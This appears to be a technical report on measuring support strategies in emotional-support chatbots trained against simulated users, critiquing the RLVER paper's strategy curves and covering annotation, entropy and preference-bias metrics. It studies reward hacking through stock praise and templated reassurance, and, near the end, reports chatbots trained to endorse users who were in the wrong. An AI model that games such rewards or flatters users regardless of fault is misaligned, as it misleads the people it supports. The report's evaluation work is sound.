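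But the overall rate doesn't show which replies a user accepts. In the invented example below, half of all replies suit the user's need.

| Simulated user | Accepts suitable replies | Accepts unsuitable replies | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |
| Strict about everything | 45% | 20% | 32.5% |
| Strict mainly about fit | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |

The two strict users have the same overall acceptance rate, but the last one would train a chatbot much better. It accepts suitable replies twelve times as often as unsuitable ones, while the user who is strict about everything accepts them just over twice as often. As in the earlier example comparing praise with a tailored reply, the important measure is how much more reward a chatbot gets for responding to the right need. A developer should therefore calculate the acceptance rate separately for each combination of strategy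 and hidden intention.

The chatbots trained with the strict user got the lower scores reported earlier when they were tested with the receptive user. Wang and colleagues also tested the chatbots with the strict user.

| Training | Score with the receptive user | Score with the strict user |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive user, no reasoning step | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Receptive user, reasoning step | 79.2 | 59.6 |
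| Strict user, no reasoning step | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| Strict user, reasoning step | 66.4 | 44.7 |

Training with the strict user gave worse results even in tests with that user. The chatbot trained without a reasoning step hardly improved on the untrained model in any of the five skills that a judge rated. The version with a reasoning step got better at empathy, insight and adapting its style, but worse at offering solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because few of its conversations reached the point where advice was appropriate.

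The strict simulated user was also more reserved than the receptive one. It scored 63.6% on a measure of how clearly the simulated users expressed their emotions and needs, against 78.6% for the receptive user. To separate the effects of strictness and reserve, a developer could train against four simulated users: receptive and open, receptive and reserved, strict and open, and strict and reserved.

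Other experiments support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that too little feedback was part of the problem. The simulated user in EIBench gives generic replies little credit and discounts repeated strategies. When Zhu and colleagues trained a small model with feedback after every turn, its score rose from −22.4 to +22.4. With only the final score as a reward, it reached −4.9 and stopped improving after about 80 steps. They didn't compare strict and lenient users, but the result suggests that a chatbot can learn well from a demanding user if the feedback shows which replies helped.

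The difficulty of the simulated users also has to suit the chatbot. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* describes training with simulated users who differed in openness, distress and trust, including some who rejected generic reassurance. When these users were chosen at random during training, the chatbot scored 69.4 on SAGE's test, slightly below the 72.0 it averaged when trained with the ordinary users. When training favoured the kinds of user it succeeded with about half the time, the score rose to 79.2. The amount of practice was the same in each case.

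Developers can also compare simulated users by how well the chatbots trained with them do with other users. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models can badly distort how difficult a conversation is. It describes a simulator trained on human conversations and used to train agents in eight settings. Those agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when both were tested with nine user models not used to train either group. For emotional support, a developer could briefly train a chatbot with each candidate simulator, then test it on users played by a different language model. The fixed-reply chatbots should be tested the same way, because a template that works on one simulated user may also work on the next.

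## Labelling and counting support strategies

To track how a chatbot's replies change during training, developers usually run every checkpoint through the same scenarios, label the support strategies in each reply, and count how often each label appears. They can then plot the counts against training steps. But a template with no label of its own won't show up in the plot, and labelling errors can look like changes in behaviour.

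### Three label sets

ESConv's eight categories are the closest thing to a standard for labelling support strategies. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), for example, uses them to compare real and simulated counselling conversations. The categories separate questions, suggestions and information, but put praise and reassurance under one label. How often ESConv's human supporters used each strategy is also a doubtful target for a chatbot. The supporters were peers, who often talk about themselves or make small talk, and professional counselling norms discourage both.

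For RLVER, Wang and colleagues used eleven strategies in five groups.

| Group | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Praise | Praising the user's qualities; positive thoughts; actions |
| Deep empathy | Restating the problem with empathy; recognising the hidden intention; agreeing by saying "I'd feel the same"; telling a story of one's own |
| Emotional venting | Offering to listen; helping the user let out negative feelings |
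| Advice provision | Advice specific to the user's situation |
| Problem analysis | Analysing the user's problem |

The set of eleven strategies has no label for questions or for general advice. The same paper also lists 24 labels that Wang and colleagues used for a different analysis. Eleven of these correspond to the eleven strategies. The other thirteen include five kinds of question, sympathy that mentions no detail of the problem, promises of companionship, and general advice. Many template replies consist of the last three. If a chatbot switched from specific to general advice, a plot of the eleven strategies would show a fall in advice but no corresponding rise in another strategy.

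The third set comes from *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which compares how people and language models reply to someone in distress. It has ten labels, called tactics: emotional expression ("I'm so sorry"), validation ("that makes sense"), empowerment ("you've got this"), paraphrasing, reappraisal (offering a new way to see the situation), self-disclosure, information, advice, assistance (offering to help personally) and questioning.

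The table applies each set's definitions to six short sentences.

| Sentence | ESConv | RLVER's eleven | Ten tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're not alone." | Affirmation and reassurance | No clear match | Validation |
| "I'm here for you." | Affirmation and reassurance | Offering to listen, at best | Assistance |
| "Try to communicate more." | Providing suggestions | No match | Advice |
| "What did your manager say?" | Question | No match | Questioning |
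| "You did so well." | Affirmation and reassurance | Praising actions | Empowerment |
| "You did so well to refuse that deadline." | Affirmation and reassurance | Praising actions | Empowerment, then paraphrasing |

The first two sentences are the stock phrases that Wang and colleagues noticed in their models. ESConv's labels cover both phrases but group them with praise. In the ten tactics, the phrases fall under two separate labels, so a developer looking for stock reassurance would have to check both labels.

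It is safer to start with too many labels than too few, because merging labels later is easy and splitting one means labelling everything again. *EmoDynamiX* (2024), for example, combines advice, giving options and goal-setting from the AnnoMI dataset into a single label for suggestions, to match the ESConv dataset.

### Stock praise and specific praise

ESConv and RLVER give the last two sentences in the table the same label, even though "You did so well" would suit anyone and the longer sentence refers to something the user did. Under the ten tactics, the longer sentence also gets a paraphrasing label, but so would "It's great that you reached out", which suits every user who writes in.

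The examples in RLVER's longer list have the same problem. The label for praising a user's qualities covers both "Your inner qualities are unique and the most attractive part of you" and praise for persisting when the user wasn't optimistic. A rise in this label could mean that the chatbot is responding more to what users do, or that it has learned to flatter them.

A developer therefore needs to measure a reply's depth as well as label its strategy. Wang and colleagues wrote a five-level scale for empathic depth, and the examples here paraphrase theirs.

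| Level | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers a stock phrase unrelated to the situation | "I'm sorry." |
| 2 | Names a feeling that the user has stated | "You sound sad." |
| 3 | Connects the feeling to what happened | "Of course you're disappointed that nobody noticed your work." |
| 4 | Describes a deeper feeling that the user hasn't stated | "It may feel as though your worth is being chipped away." |
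| 5 | Connects the feeling to the user's personal values | "Fairness matters to you, and this goes against it." |

AnnoMI uses a simpler version of this idea, labelling reflections of what a client has said as simple or complex. A developer would have to write a new scale for praise, perhaps with "you're amazing" at level 1 and praise for a particular action at level 3. Wang and colleagues' separate scale for advice already works this way, with slogans at level 1 and general advice at level 2.

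Suppose praise appears in 40% of turns at both an early and a late checkpoint, but the share of that praise at level 1 or 2 rises from a quarter to three quarters. The plot of praise is flat, even though stock praise has risen from 10% to 30% of turns.

Wang and colleagues had a language model use the scale to rate whole dialogues, so a developer would need to check that it works on single replies before using it that way. The scale is also better for detecting empty phrases than for detecting elaborate templates. A chatbot could tell every user that an event had offended their sense of fairness, and a judge that reads one dialogue at a time might give every dialogue a 5.

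### Phrases, turns and dialogues

Developers can count strategies by phrase, turn or dialogue. Gueorguieva and colleagues gave each phrase one tactic label, which preserved the order of tactics within a reply. They counted consecutive phrases with the same tactic once, so six tips in a row count as one instance of advice. Wang and colleagues labelled turns, and a judge listed every strategy it found in each reply.

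The share of dialogues that contain a strategy is the least informative measure. If a strategy appears at random in 30% of turns, about 94% of eight-turn dialogues will contain it at least once (1 − 0.7⁸), so the figure has little room to rise. Counting how many times a strategy appears per dialogue avoids this, but the count depends on dialogue length. In RLVER, for example, failed dialogues end early, so the average dialogue gets longer as the chatbot improves. If the chatbot praises the user in every second turn and its dialogues grow from four turns to eight, praise per dialogue doubles, while the share of turns that contain praise stays at 50%.

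Human supporters also change strategies as a conversation progresses. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, sorted samples from ESConv by stage. Questions made up 24.8% of the human supporters' strategies in the exploration stage but 7.0% in the action stage, while suggestions rose from 8.4% to 24.4%. A chatbot could match the overall averages without making this shift, so a developer should also plot early and late turns separately.

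Another choice is whether to allow more than one label per turn. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) found that 17.7% of the 15,325 supporter turns in a 1,300-conversation version of ESConv used two or more strategies. Allowing only one label per turn would discard at least 3,041 labels, about a sixth of the total. The loss would be far greater for chatbots, because the language models that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested used about five different tactics per reply, and a single label would miss about four of them.

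When turns have several labels, the percentages add up to more than 100%. They also tend to rise together when replies get longer, so the developer should plot reply length alongside them. The most flexible record is a table with one row per labelled phrase and columns for the checkpoint, scenario, hidden intention, turn number, label and depth. The developer can calculate all the other counts from this table.

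### Human and model annotators

People can label a few hundred replies, but labelling thousands at every checkpoint usually requires a language model. Gueorguieva and colleagues used both. Three people first labelled the same 100 replies, which contained 787 sentences, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

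An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three people reached 0.78, and one of them then labelled the remaining replies alone. They agreed less on the order of tactics. Turning one person's sequence of about 10.6 tactics into another's took an average of 3.68 insertions, deletions or substitutions.

For a larger second study, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the annotator, after testing it on 593 replies that people had labelled. They measured its accuracy with F1, which combines the share of true cases found (recall) and the share of flagged cases that are correct (precision). A perfect annotator scores 1. The average was 0.70, but it varied widely:

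- **Assistance, advice, self-disclosure and questioning:** 0.81 to 0.91
- **Paraphrasing:** 0.74
- **Empowerment and information:** 0.63 and 0.62
- **Validation and emotional expression:** 0.59 and 0.57
- **Reappraisal:** 0.45

Stock sympathy and encouragement mostly fall under empowerment, validation and emotional expression, and this annotator was fairly weak on those labels. A developer who saw only the average of 0.70 would miss this, so developers need to check agreement for each label.

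Gueorguieva and colleagues avoided bias by choosing an annotator that hadn't written any of the replies. In RLVER, DeepSeek-V3 both played the simulated users and labelled the strategies, so the labels and the reward may contain the same mistakes. A developer should use different models for simulating users and labelling strategies, and hide the checkpoint number from the annotator.

### Correcting for annotator error

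Even a fairly accurate annotator can badly overstate how often a rare strategy appears. Suppose 5% of replies contain general advice, and the annotator catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In 1,000 replies, it correctly flags 45 of the 50 true cases and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. The measured frequency is therefore 14%, and about two thirds of the flagged replies contain no general advice.

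If *s* is the share of true cases that the annotator catches and *f* is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags, then

true frequency = (reported frequency − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Here this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, the correct answer.

Errors of this kind also make changes look smaller than they are. If general advice rose from 5% to 45% of replies, the same annotator would report a rise from 14% to 46%, making a ninefold increase look roughly threefold.

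The correction depends on accurate estimates of *s* and *f*. If the annotator flagged 12% of the replies without the strategy instead of 10%, a reported 14% would mean a true frequency of 2.6%, about half the first estimate. Estimating a 10% false-alarm rate to within about two points takes around 900 hand-labelled replies that don't contain the strategy. That is a lot of work for one label, so it makes sense to concentrate on the few strategies that matter most.

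The error rates can also change during training. Longer replies give an annotator more chances to label a strategy that isn't there. If *f* rose from 10% to 20% while true use stayed at 5%, the reported frequency would rise from 14% to 23.5%. The developer should therefore hand-label samples from at least an early and a late checkpoint.

A published F1 can't replace these two rates, because F1 depends on how common the strategy is. The annotator in this example has an F1 of 0.47 when 5% of replies contain general advice and 0.89 when 45% do, even though its error rates are the same. Reappraisal's low F1 of 0.45 may therefore be partly due to rarity.

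### A template in models before emotional-support training

Gueorguieva and colleagues found that general-purpose language models already tend to follow a template when they comfort someone. In their first study, 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields wrote 290 replies to 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each replied to all 101 posts. The researchers asked the people to write as a close friend would, and the models to write 100 to 150 words as peer supporters.

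Another 500 people rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' replies averaged 4.18, 4.14 and 4.20. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the human replies averaged 234 words, compared with 147 for Llama and 166 for Qwen.

People and models both used about five different tactics per reply, but the models used the same ones almost every time. Paraphrasing appeared in 97% to 100% of the models' replies, validation in 90% to 96%, and advice in 89% to 99%. A developer who only counted the different tactics in each reply would have missed this repetition.

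To look for a fixed order, the researchers gave each tactic a letter and wrote each reply as a string of letters. They then described templates with regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text:

- **[PV]+** means one or more tactics in a row, each either paraphrasing (P) or validation (V).
- **X?** means that an emotional expression (X) may or may not appear at that point.

The other letters are A for advice, I for information, E for empowerment and R for reappraisal. The longest template was

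X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

The reply first conveys understanding and validates the user's feelings. It then alternates between practical help and encouragement.

One invented reply reads, "I'm so sorry (X). You were passed over after three years (P), and that would hurt anyone (V). You could ask for feedback (A), since many companies keep written notes (I). It doesn't mean your work was poor (R). Maybe write down two questions tonight (A)." Its labels form the string XPVAIRA, which fits the template through the second [AIP]+, where the reply ends. The researchers counted such a reply as a match because a shortened version of the template covers all of it.

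The second study used 1,000 new Reddit posts, with the top-voted comment of at least 100 words on each as the human reply. Newer models from the same three families generated 2,962 replies. The table shows how many replies fitted the template and, on average, how much of each matching reply the template covered.

| Writer | Replies that fit | Share of a matching reply covered |
|---|---|---|
| People with psychology degrees (study 1) | 40.3% | 81.7% |
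| GPT-4 Turbo (study 1) | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (study 1) | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (study 1) | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit users (study 2) | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o (study 2) | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (study 2) | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 (study 2) | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The second study is the better test because the researchers had developed the template on data from the first. The models' match rates fell in the second study but stayed far above the human rate. Some of the fall could also come from people labelling the first study and Claude labelling the second. Claude's weakness at labelling encouragement matters less here than it would in a plot of single tactics, because validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal are interchangeable in the template's later parts.

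The 6.4% for Reddit users exaggerates the contrast with the models because the template has no place for self-disclosure, which 68.2% of the Reddit comments included. None of the models' replies in the first study included any. The psychology graduates are a fairer comparison, and 40% of their replies fitted the template. That comparison is still imperfect because the figure pools 27 writers, each of whom may have had a habitual structure, whereas each model is in effect a single writer.

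The template is also loose enough that some replies would fit it whatever order their tactics came in. A developer who uses it should shuffle the tactics within each reply and run the match again. If the shuffled replies fit nearly as often as the originals, the chatbot tends to reuse the same tactics but not in a fixed order.

Following the template doesn't make a reply bad, and the ratings suggest that people like templated replies. However, each rater saw only four to eight replies, each to a different post. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the pattern after several interactions, but their experiment didn't test this. The models also wrote only one reply to each post, so the results don't show how they behave over a whole conversation.

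A template in the final model may have been there before training. RLVER began with a small Qwen2.5 model, and the Qwen2.5 model in this study had the highest match rate. The prompts and setting were different, so the figure may not carry over, but it is a good reason for developers to label the untrained checkpoint too. If 85% of a trained chatbot's replies fit the template, a starting figure of 30% would suggest that training created the pattern, but a starting figure of 90% would not.

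### Strategy entropy

A plot with ten or more lines is hard to read, so it helps to have one number for how varied the strategies are. Strategy entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is strategy *i*'s share of all the labels. Dividing by log *N*, where *N* is the number of strategies, gives a scale from 0, when the chatbot uses only one strategy, to 1, when it uses all of them equally often.

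Based on the shares given at the start of this report, the human supporters in ESConv score about 0.95 on this scale. A chatbot whose labels were 70% reassurance, 20% reflection of feelings and 10% suggestions would score 0.39. A fall from 0.95 to 0.39 during training would be a clear warning.

High entropy doesn't rule out a template, though. A chatbot that took every user through all eight strategies in the same order would get the maximum score of 1. Labelling errors also raise entropy. If a chatbot only gave reassurance, but the annotator mislabelled 10% of its replies evenly across the other seven categories, the score would be 0.25 instead of 0.

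*Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates entropy from several replies to the same conversation. The two measures are useful together. A chatbot that adapts to its users should have high entropy across conversations but lower entropy across repeated replies to the same one. Picking strategies at random gives high entropy on both measures, and always praising gives low entropy on both.

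### Preference bias

Kang and colleagues' measure, preference bias, compares the chatbot's choices with those of ESConv's human supporters. The chatbot reads part of a conversation and chooses the next strategy. Let *w*ᵢⱼ be the number of times it chose strategy *i* when the human had used *j*. Each strategy gets a preference score *p*ᵢ, which starts at 1 and is repeatedly updated:

new *p*ᵢ = [Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)] / [Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)].

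A strategy's score rises when the chatbot uses it in place of others and falls when the chatbot uses others in place of it. Kang and colleagues then scale the scores so that they average 1. Preference bias, *B*, is their standard deviation:

*B* = √(Σ(*p*ᵢ − 1)² / *N*).

Suppose there are only two strategies, praise and questions. The chatbot praises 30 times when the human asked a question, and asks a question 10 times when the human praised. Praise then gets three times the score of questions. Scaled to average 1, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so *B* is 0.5. Cases where the chatbot agreed with the human don't affect *B*. If the chatbot had made each mistake 30 times, *B* would be 0, even though the chatbot would have been wrong more often.

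With eight strategies, *B* can't exceed √7, or about 2.65, and results at that limit need careful reading. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model on example conversations raised *B* from 1.18 to 2.65, while the paper's own training method gave 1.11. The fine-tuned model can't have used one strategy for everything, as the 2.65 seems to imply, because its F1, averaged over the strategies, was about 30%. A model that always chose the same one of eight strategies couldn't score above 12.5%.

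More likely, the model always used one particular strategy when the human had used it, and sometimes used it in place of others. That strategy's score then grows without limit relative to the rest, and *B* goes to its maximum even if the model made few mistakes. A developer who sees a value near 2.65 should check the underlying counts.

The evidence that preference bias harms users is mixed. Kang and colleagues had people rate how satisfied the user would be with ChatGPT's replies. When a separate model chose the strategy, the preference bias score, *B*, fell from 1.38 to 0.36, and the share of replies rated below 3 out of 5 fell from 16.7% to 8.0%. But the strategies also became more accurate, which could explain the better ratings. Two methods with similar accuracy, one with a *B* of 0.95 and the other 1.53, make a better comparison. People preferred the first to plain ChatGPT in 52.1%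 of cases and the second in 50.5%, a difference too small to show much.

Preference bias also requires human choices for comparison, so a developer can calculate it on ESConv but not on new conversations with simulated users. The metric counts the human supporter's choice as the right one, although another strategy might have worked equally well. Entropy requires no human reference, so it is easier to plot at every checkpoint.

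## What one published set of strategy curves shows

The RLVER paper (Wang et al., ICLR 2026) plots how often the chatbot used each group of support strategies during training, and how the simulated user's mood changed when it used them. Wang and colleagues concluded from these curves that the chatbot had learned real empathy instead of shortcuts. The curves fit that conclusion, but most of them would look much the same if the chatbot had learned a template.

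### Frequency and contribution

DeepSeek-V3 read dialogues from a series of checkpoints and listed every strategy it found in each reply. Wang and colleagues then plotted two numbers for each of their five groups: praise, deep empathy, emotional venting, advice and problem analysis. One is strategy frequency. The other is strategy contribution, the average change in the user's emotion score over the turns in which the chatbot used a strategy:

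SC = (1/*N*) Σ Δ*e*ᵢ.

*N* is the number of those turns, and Δ*e*ᵢ is the change in the emotion score after turn *i*. If the chatbot praised a user in four turns and the score changed by +6, +2, −1 and +5, the contribution of praise would be +3.

The plots cover four training runs: PPO and GRPO, each with and without the private reasoning step, which the paper calls "think-then-say". The PPO curves run for 350 training steps and the GRPO curves for 210.

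| Measure | Run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of deep empathy | PPO with reasoning | Rose from 0.8 to 6.53 |
| Frequency of deep empathy | PPO without reasoning | Ended at 2.1 |
| Contribution of deep empathy | PPO with reasoning | Rose markedly (+4.09) |
| Frequency of advice | All four | Stayed below 1.1 |
| Contribution of advice | PPO with reasoning | Rose from −4.0 to above zero |

At the start of training, nearly every strategy contributed negatively. As training went on, praise and deep empathy became much more common and their contributions turned strongly positive. Emotional venting also became more common and more effective. Advice and problem analysis stayed rare, and their contributions fluctuated. In the runs without reasoning, some of the main strategies declined towards the end. The GRPO curves were less smooth than those for PPO with reasoning and occasionally rose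 sharply, as the curve for emotional venting did.

Wang and colleagues regard advice and analysis as the low-effort shortcuts, since a chatbot can hand out solutions without understanding anyone. They argue that the emotion score kept the chatbot from exploiting these shortcuts because the score follows fixed reasoning steps, which makes it consistent. The chatbot still rarely gave advice, but its advice began to help, and they take this as a sign that it had learned when and how to give it.

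This argument is reasonable, because there is no obvious reason a chatbot that had only learned to repeat one move would get better at the moves it rarely made. The point about consistency is weaker, because a consistent score will reward a stock line every time if the simulated user responds well to it.

### Why contributions rise with the score

A user's final emotion score is the starting score plus the changes at each turn. Training rewards the final score, so a successful run has to raise the average change per turn, whatever the chatbot has learned. Even a strategy with no effect of its own will appear to improve, because the turns that contain it are getting better for other reasons.

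RLVER's scores give an idea of how large this effect is. PPO with reasoning raised the average final score from 13.3 to 79.2, a gain of 65.9 points over dialogues of at most ten turns. If users started from the same score before and after training, and that score lay between the two averages, the average change per turn must have risen by at least 6.6 points. Advice's contribution began at −4.0, so unless it ended above +2.6, it rose by less than the average change per turn did. RLVER describes the final value only as positive.

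A better measure would subtract the average change over all turns at the same checkpoint. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, turns with advice | −4 | +1 |
| Average change, all turns | −3 | +4 |
| Difference | −1 | −3 |

The contribution of advice turns positive here, yet advice falls further behind the chatbot's other replies.

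The negative values at the start need the same caution. Wang and colleagues take them to mean that the original model lacked empathetic skill. That may be true, but 76% of the model's dialogues ended with the user's score below 10, so almost any strategy it used would have coincided with a falling mood.

### Two strategies in one reply

The formula assigns the whole change in mood to every strategy in a reply. Suppose that restating the user's problem with empathy raises the mood score by 5 and that advice lowers it by 2. Early in training, the chatbot gives advice without any other strategy, so the contribution of advice is −2. Later, it adds the same advice to an empathetic restatement. The score rises by 3, so the contribution of advice becomes +3, even though the advice itself still lowers the score by 2.

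The published rise in the contribution of advice could have happened this way. Replies got longer in all four runs, which leaves more room for several strategies in the same reply.

A regression can divide the credit:

Δ*e* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + error.

Each *x* is 1 if the reply contains that strategy and 0 if it doesn't, and each *b* estimates how much adding that strategy changes the score if the others stay the same. This method can't separate the effects of strategies that always appear together. In that case, a developer could delete the advice from a sample of replies and compare the simulated user's reactions to both versions.

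### Which strategies are the shortcuts

Praise rose markedly while advice and analysis stayed rare, although only 57 of the 500 training scenarios involve a user who wants praise. In 184, the user wants advice, a critical analysis or an explanation of other people's behaviour. Praise is at least as easy to produce as advice, and RLVER's standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement.

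That means low advice and high praise can't count as evidence against a template. The extra praise isn't necessarily a shortcut, though, because people who came for something else may still welcome some praise. Separate curves for each hidden intention would be far more informative.

The advice curve also leaves out general advice, which would make the best shortcut. The paper's longer list has a label for it, but the eleven plotted strategies cover advice only when it is specific to the user. If DeepSeek-V3 used the longer list, Wang and colleagues had a count of general advice and didn't plot it. If it used the eleven, it had to ignore general advice or label it as specific. Either way, a chatbot could have given far more ready-made advice without the curve showing it.

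The name "deep empathy" overstates what most of the group's four strategies require. Only one, recognising the hidden intention, requires the chatbot to work out something the user hasn't said. Another is agreeing with the user by claiming to feel the same. The longer list illustrates it with "If it were me, I would probably explode on the spot!", which would suit almost anyone with a grievance. The eightfold rise in deep empathy could have come from any of the four.

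Recognising the hidden intention is also the label made least reliable by using DeepSeek-V3 both to play the users and to label the replies. If DeepSeek-V3 tended to mistake a certain solemn phrasing for insight, the simulated user's mood would rise when the chatbot used that phrasing. Training would then make the phrasing more common, and the labels would show more deep empathy with a higher contribution.

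### What a frequency of 6.53 means

Wang and colleagues define frequency as the proportion of turns in which a strategy appears. A proportion can't exceed 1, but the axis on their plots runs from 0 to 10, and they don't explain why. At least three readings are possible.

| If 6.53 is… | Then by the end of training, deep empathy appeared… |
|---|---|
| a percentage of turns | in about one turn in fifteen |
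| a number of turns per dialogue | in most turns, since dialogues stop after eight or ten |
| a number of labels per dialogue | in perhaps half as many turns, if each had two such labels |

The percentage reading is hard to believe, because it would mean that a chatbot trained to comfort people hardly ever did so. The other two readings are more plausible, but both depend on dialogue length. If early dialogues averaged four turns and late ones eight, a rise from 0.8 to 6.53 turns per dialogue would be an eightfold increase in the count but only a fourfold increase in the share of turns, from 20% to 82%.

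If the plots count labels, the groups aren't comparable either. Deep empathy has four labels and praise has three, while advice and analysis have one each. A single reply could add up to four to the deep empathy count but only one to the advice count.

About half of RLVER's users want help with thinking instead of emotional support. On the second reading, an average of 6.53 means that the chatbot showed these users deep empathy in about five turns out of eight, even if it did so in all eight turns with the other half. With a limit of ten turns, the figure is about three out of ten. This may be good support, since people who want advice often want to feel understood first. But the chatbot would then be giving nearly everyone deep empathy, and the important question would be whether the content of that empathy changed from one user to the next.

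The paper also gives no sample size for the strategy curves. Its emotion score curves use 30 dialogues from the test set. If the strategy curves use the same 30 and count turns per dialogue, a frequency of 0.5 for advice means 15 turns at a checkpoint, and 6.53 for deep empathy means about 196. If the emotion change varies between turns with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin of error for the average change is about ±2.5 for advice and ±0.7 for deep empathy.

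The contribution of advice would therefore fluctuate even if the chatbot's advice never changed. Wang and colleagues link these fluctuations to the reward, which they say stopped the chatbot from exploiting advice, but a small sample would be enough to produce them. Thirty test dialogues would also include only about four users who wanted praise and four or five who wanted advice, too few to plot a separate curve for each group.

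### With and without the reasoning step

The largest difference in the curves is between the two PPO runs, where deep empathy reached 6.53 with reasoning and 2.1 without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps the chatbot learn and keep complex strategies, and they read the late declines in the runs without reasoning as a sign of instability.

In the runs with reasoning, the chatbot was prompted to think about the manner and content of each reply, inside special markers, before writing it. If it left out the markers, it got a reward of zero. The simulated user never reacted to these thoughts, but the planning could still help the chatbot tailor its replies.

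The two prompts differ in more than the reasoning step. The prompt with reasoning tells the chatbot to consider "emotionally intelligent reply strategies", while the one without asks for brief, casual replies with interjections and colloquial expressions. A brief reply has little room to restate someone's problem, so these style instructions might account for some of the gap in deep empathy. Giving both runs the same writing instructions would isolate the effect of reasoning.

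Dialogue length may also widen the gap. Without reasoning, 23% of the PPO chatbot's test dialogues ended with a score below 10, compared with 9% with reasoning. Failed dialogues tend to be shorter.

The late declines are also hard to interpret because the plots cover only eleven strategies. If a chatbot replaced specific praise and empathy with promises of companionship, which have no label in the plots, the plots would show its main strategies declining but not what replaced them. This would fit Wang and colleagues' impression that these runs drifted towards stock reassurance. But the chatbot may just have got worse, since the emotion score of the PPO run without reasoning also dropped near the end.

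Wang and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that PPO makes better use of the reasoning step than GRPO does. The paper reports no repeat runs with different random seeds, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Signs of skill elsewhere in the paper

The ratings of the finished chatbots are better evidence of skill than the curves. On the five-level scale for empathic depth, a language model gave PPO with reasoning an average of 3.56 and GRPO with reasoning 3.10, both well above the 1 given for stock sympathy. PPO with reasoning also scored 3.44 for insight into the user's core problem, where a 3 means identifying the central conflict and a 4 means pointing out a pattern across several events. A chatbot that only repeated comforting phrases shouldn't reach these levels, but one that used an elaborate template still might.

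Results were more mixed in another analysis, in which a language model placed the chatbots on two scales from −5 to +5, one running from solutions to empathy and the other from structured to creative. The model's instructions described the structured end as "more formulaic/routine". All four chatbots moved a long way towards empathy, and the two with reasoning reached about +4. On the structured-to-creative scale, the PPO chatbot with reasoning ended at +0.83 and the GRPO chatbot with reasoning barely crossed the midpoint, at +0.17. Both chatbots trained without reasoning stayed on the formulaic side.

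By the paper's measure, two of the four chatbots became much more empathetic in style but remained formulaic. The coordinates are rough because they are a language model's overall ratings, based on summaries and strategy counts. The model's instructions specified values between −1 and 1, and the paper doesn't explain how these became values up to 5.

The paper also prints two example dialogues with the same user, whose idea was dismissed in a meeting and who secretly wants sincere praise. The chatbot trained with PPO and reasoning writes in its private reasoning that the user needs affirmation, then praises the courage it took to speak up. The one trained without reasoning keeps offering to help polish the idea, even after the user says that hearing someone believe in them would feel better. It doesn't praise the idea until its fifth and last reply.

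In this case, the first chatbot found the user's hidden need, and the second was slow to respond even to a broad hint. But the first chatbot's last three replies all promise companionship, including "You are not alone in this". Wang and colleagues associate such lines with training without reasoning. A dialogue with a user who wanted criticism would show whether this chatbot praises only users who need it.

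Tests by another group also suggest that training improved the chatbot's skill. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Break RLVER?*, used difficult simulated users and a scoring system that penalised formulaic replies. The PPO chatbot with reasoning scored 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size.

### A later experiment with the same scenarios

Wang and colleagues expected their varied users to limit reward hacking, because no single preference would dominate. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what a chatbot learns from such a mixture. They trained the same Qwen model with GRPO on RLVER's 500 user profiles, but used a different language model to play the users and varied the share who secretly wanted validation. In RLVER's own mix, 123 users (24.6%) want validation, the same number as want either praise or agreement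 that they are not at fault.

Over the course of training, the chatbot became more likely to validate all users, rather than learning to validate some and stay candid with the rest. Among users who wanted reflection or analysis, the share it endorsed rose from 71% to 92%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the finished chatbots on 500 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the writer they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. The untrained model endorsed 34% of these writers. Training without any validation-seeking users left the figure at 34% to 36%, and each extra 10 percentage points of such users raised it by about 3 points according to one judge and 4 according to another. Two people who labelled 150 replies mostly agreed with both judges.

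The trained chatbots endorsed writers more readily, whether or not the writers were at fault. But they didn't use a template in the simplest sense, giving everyone the same answer. They still endorsed writers who weren't at fault more often than those who were, and they told the two apart at least as well as before. A developer who looked only for identical replies would miss the change.

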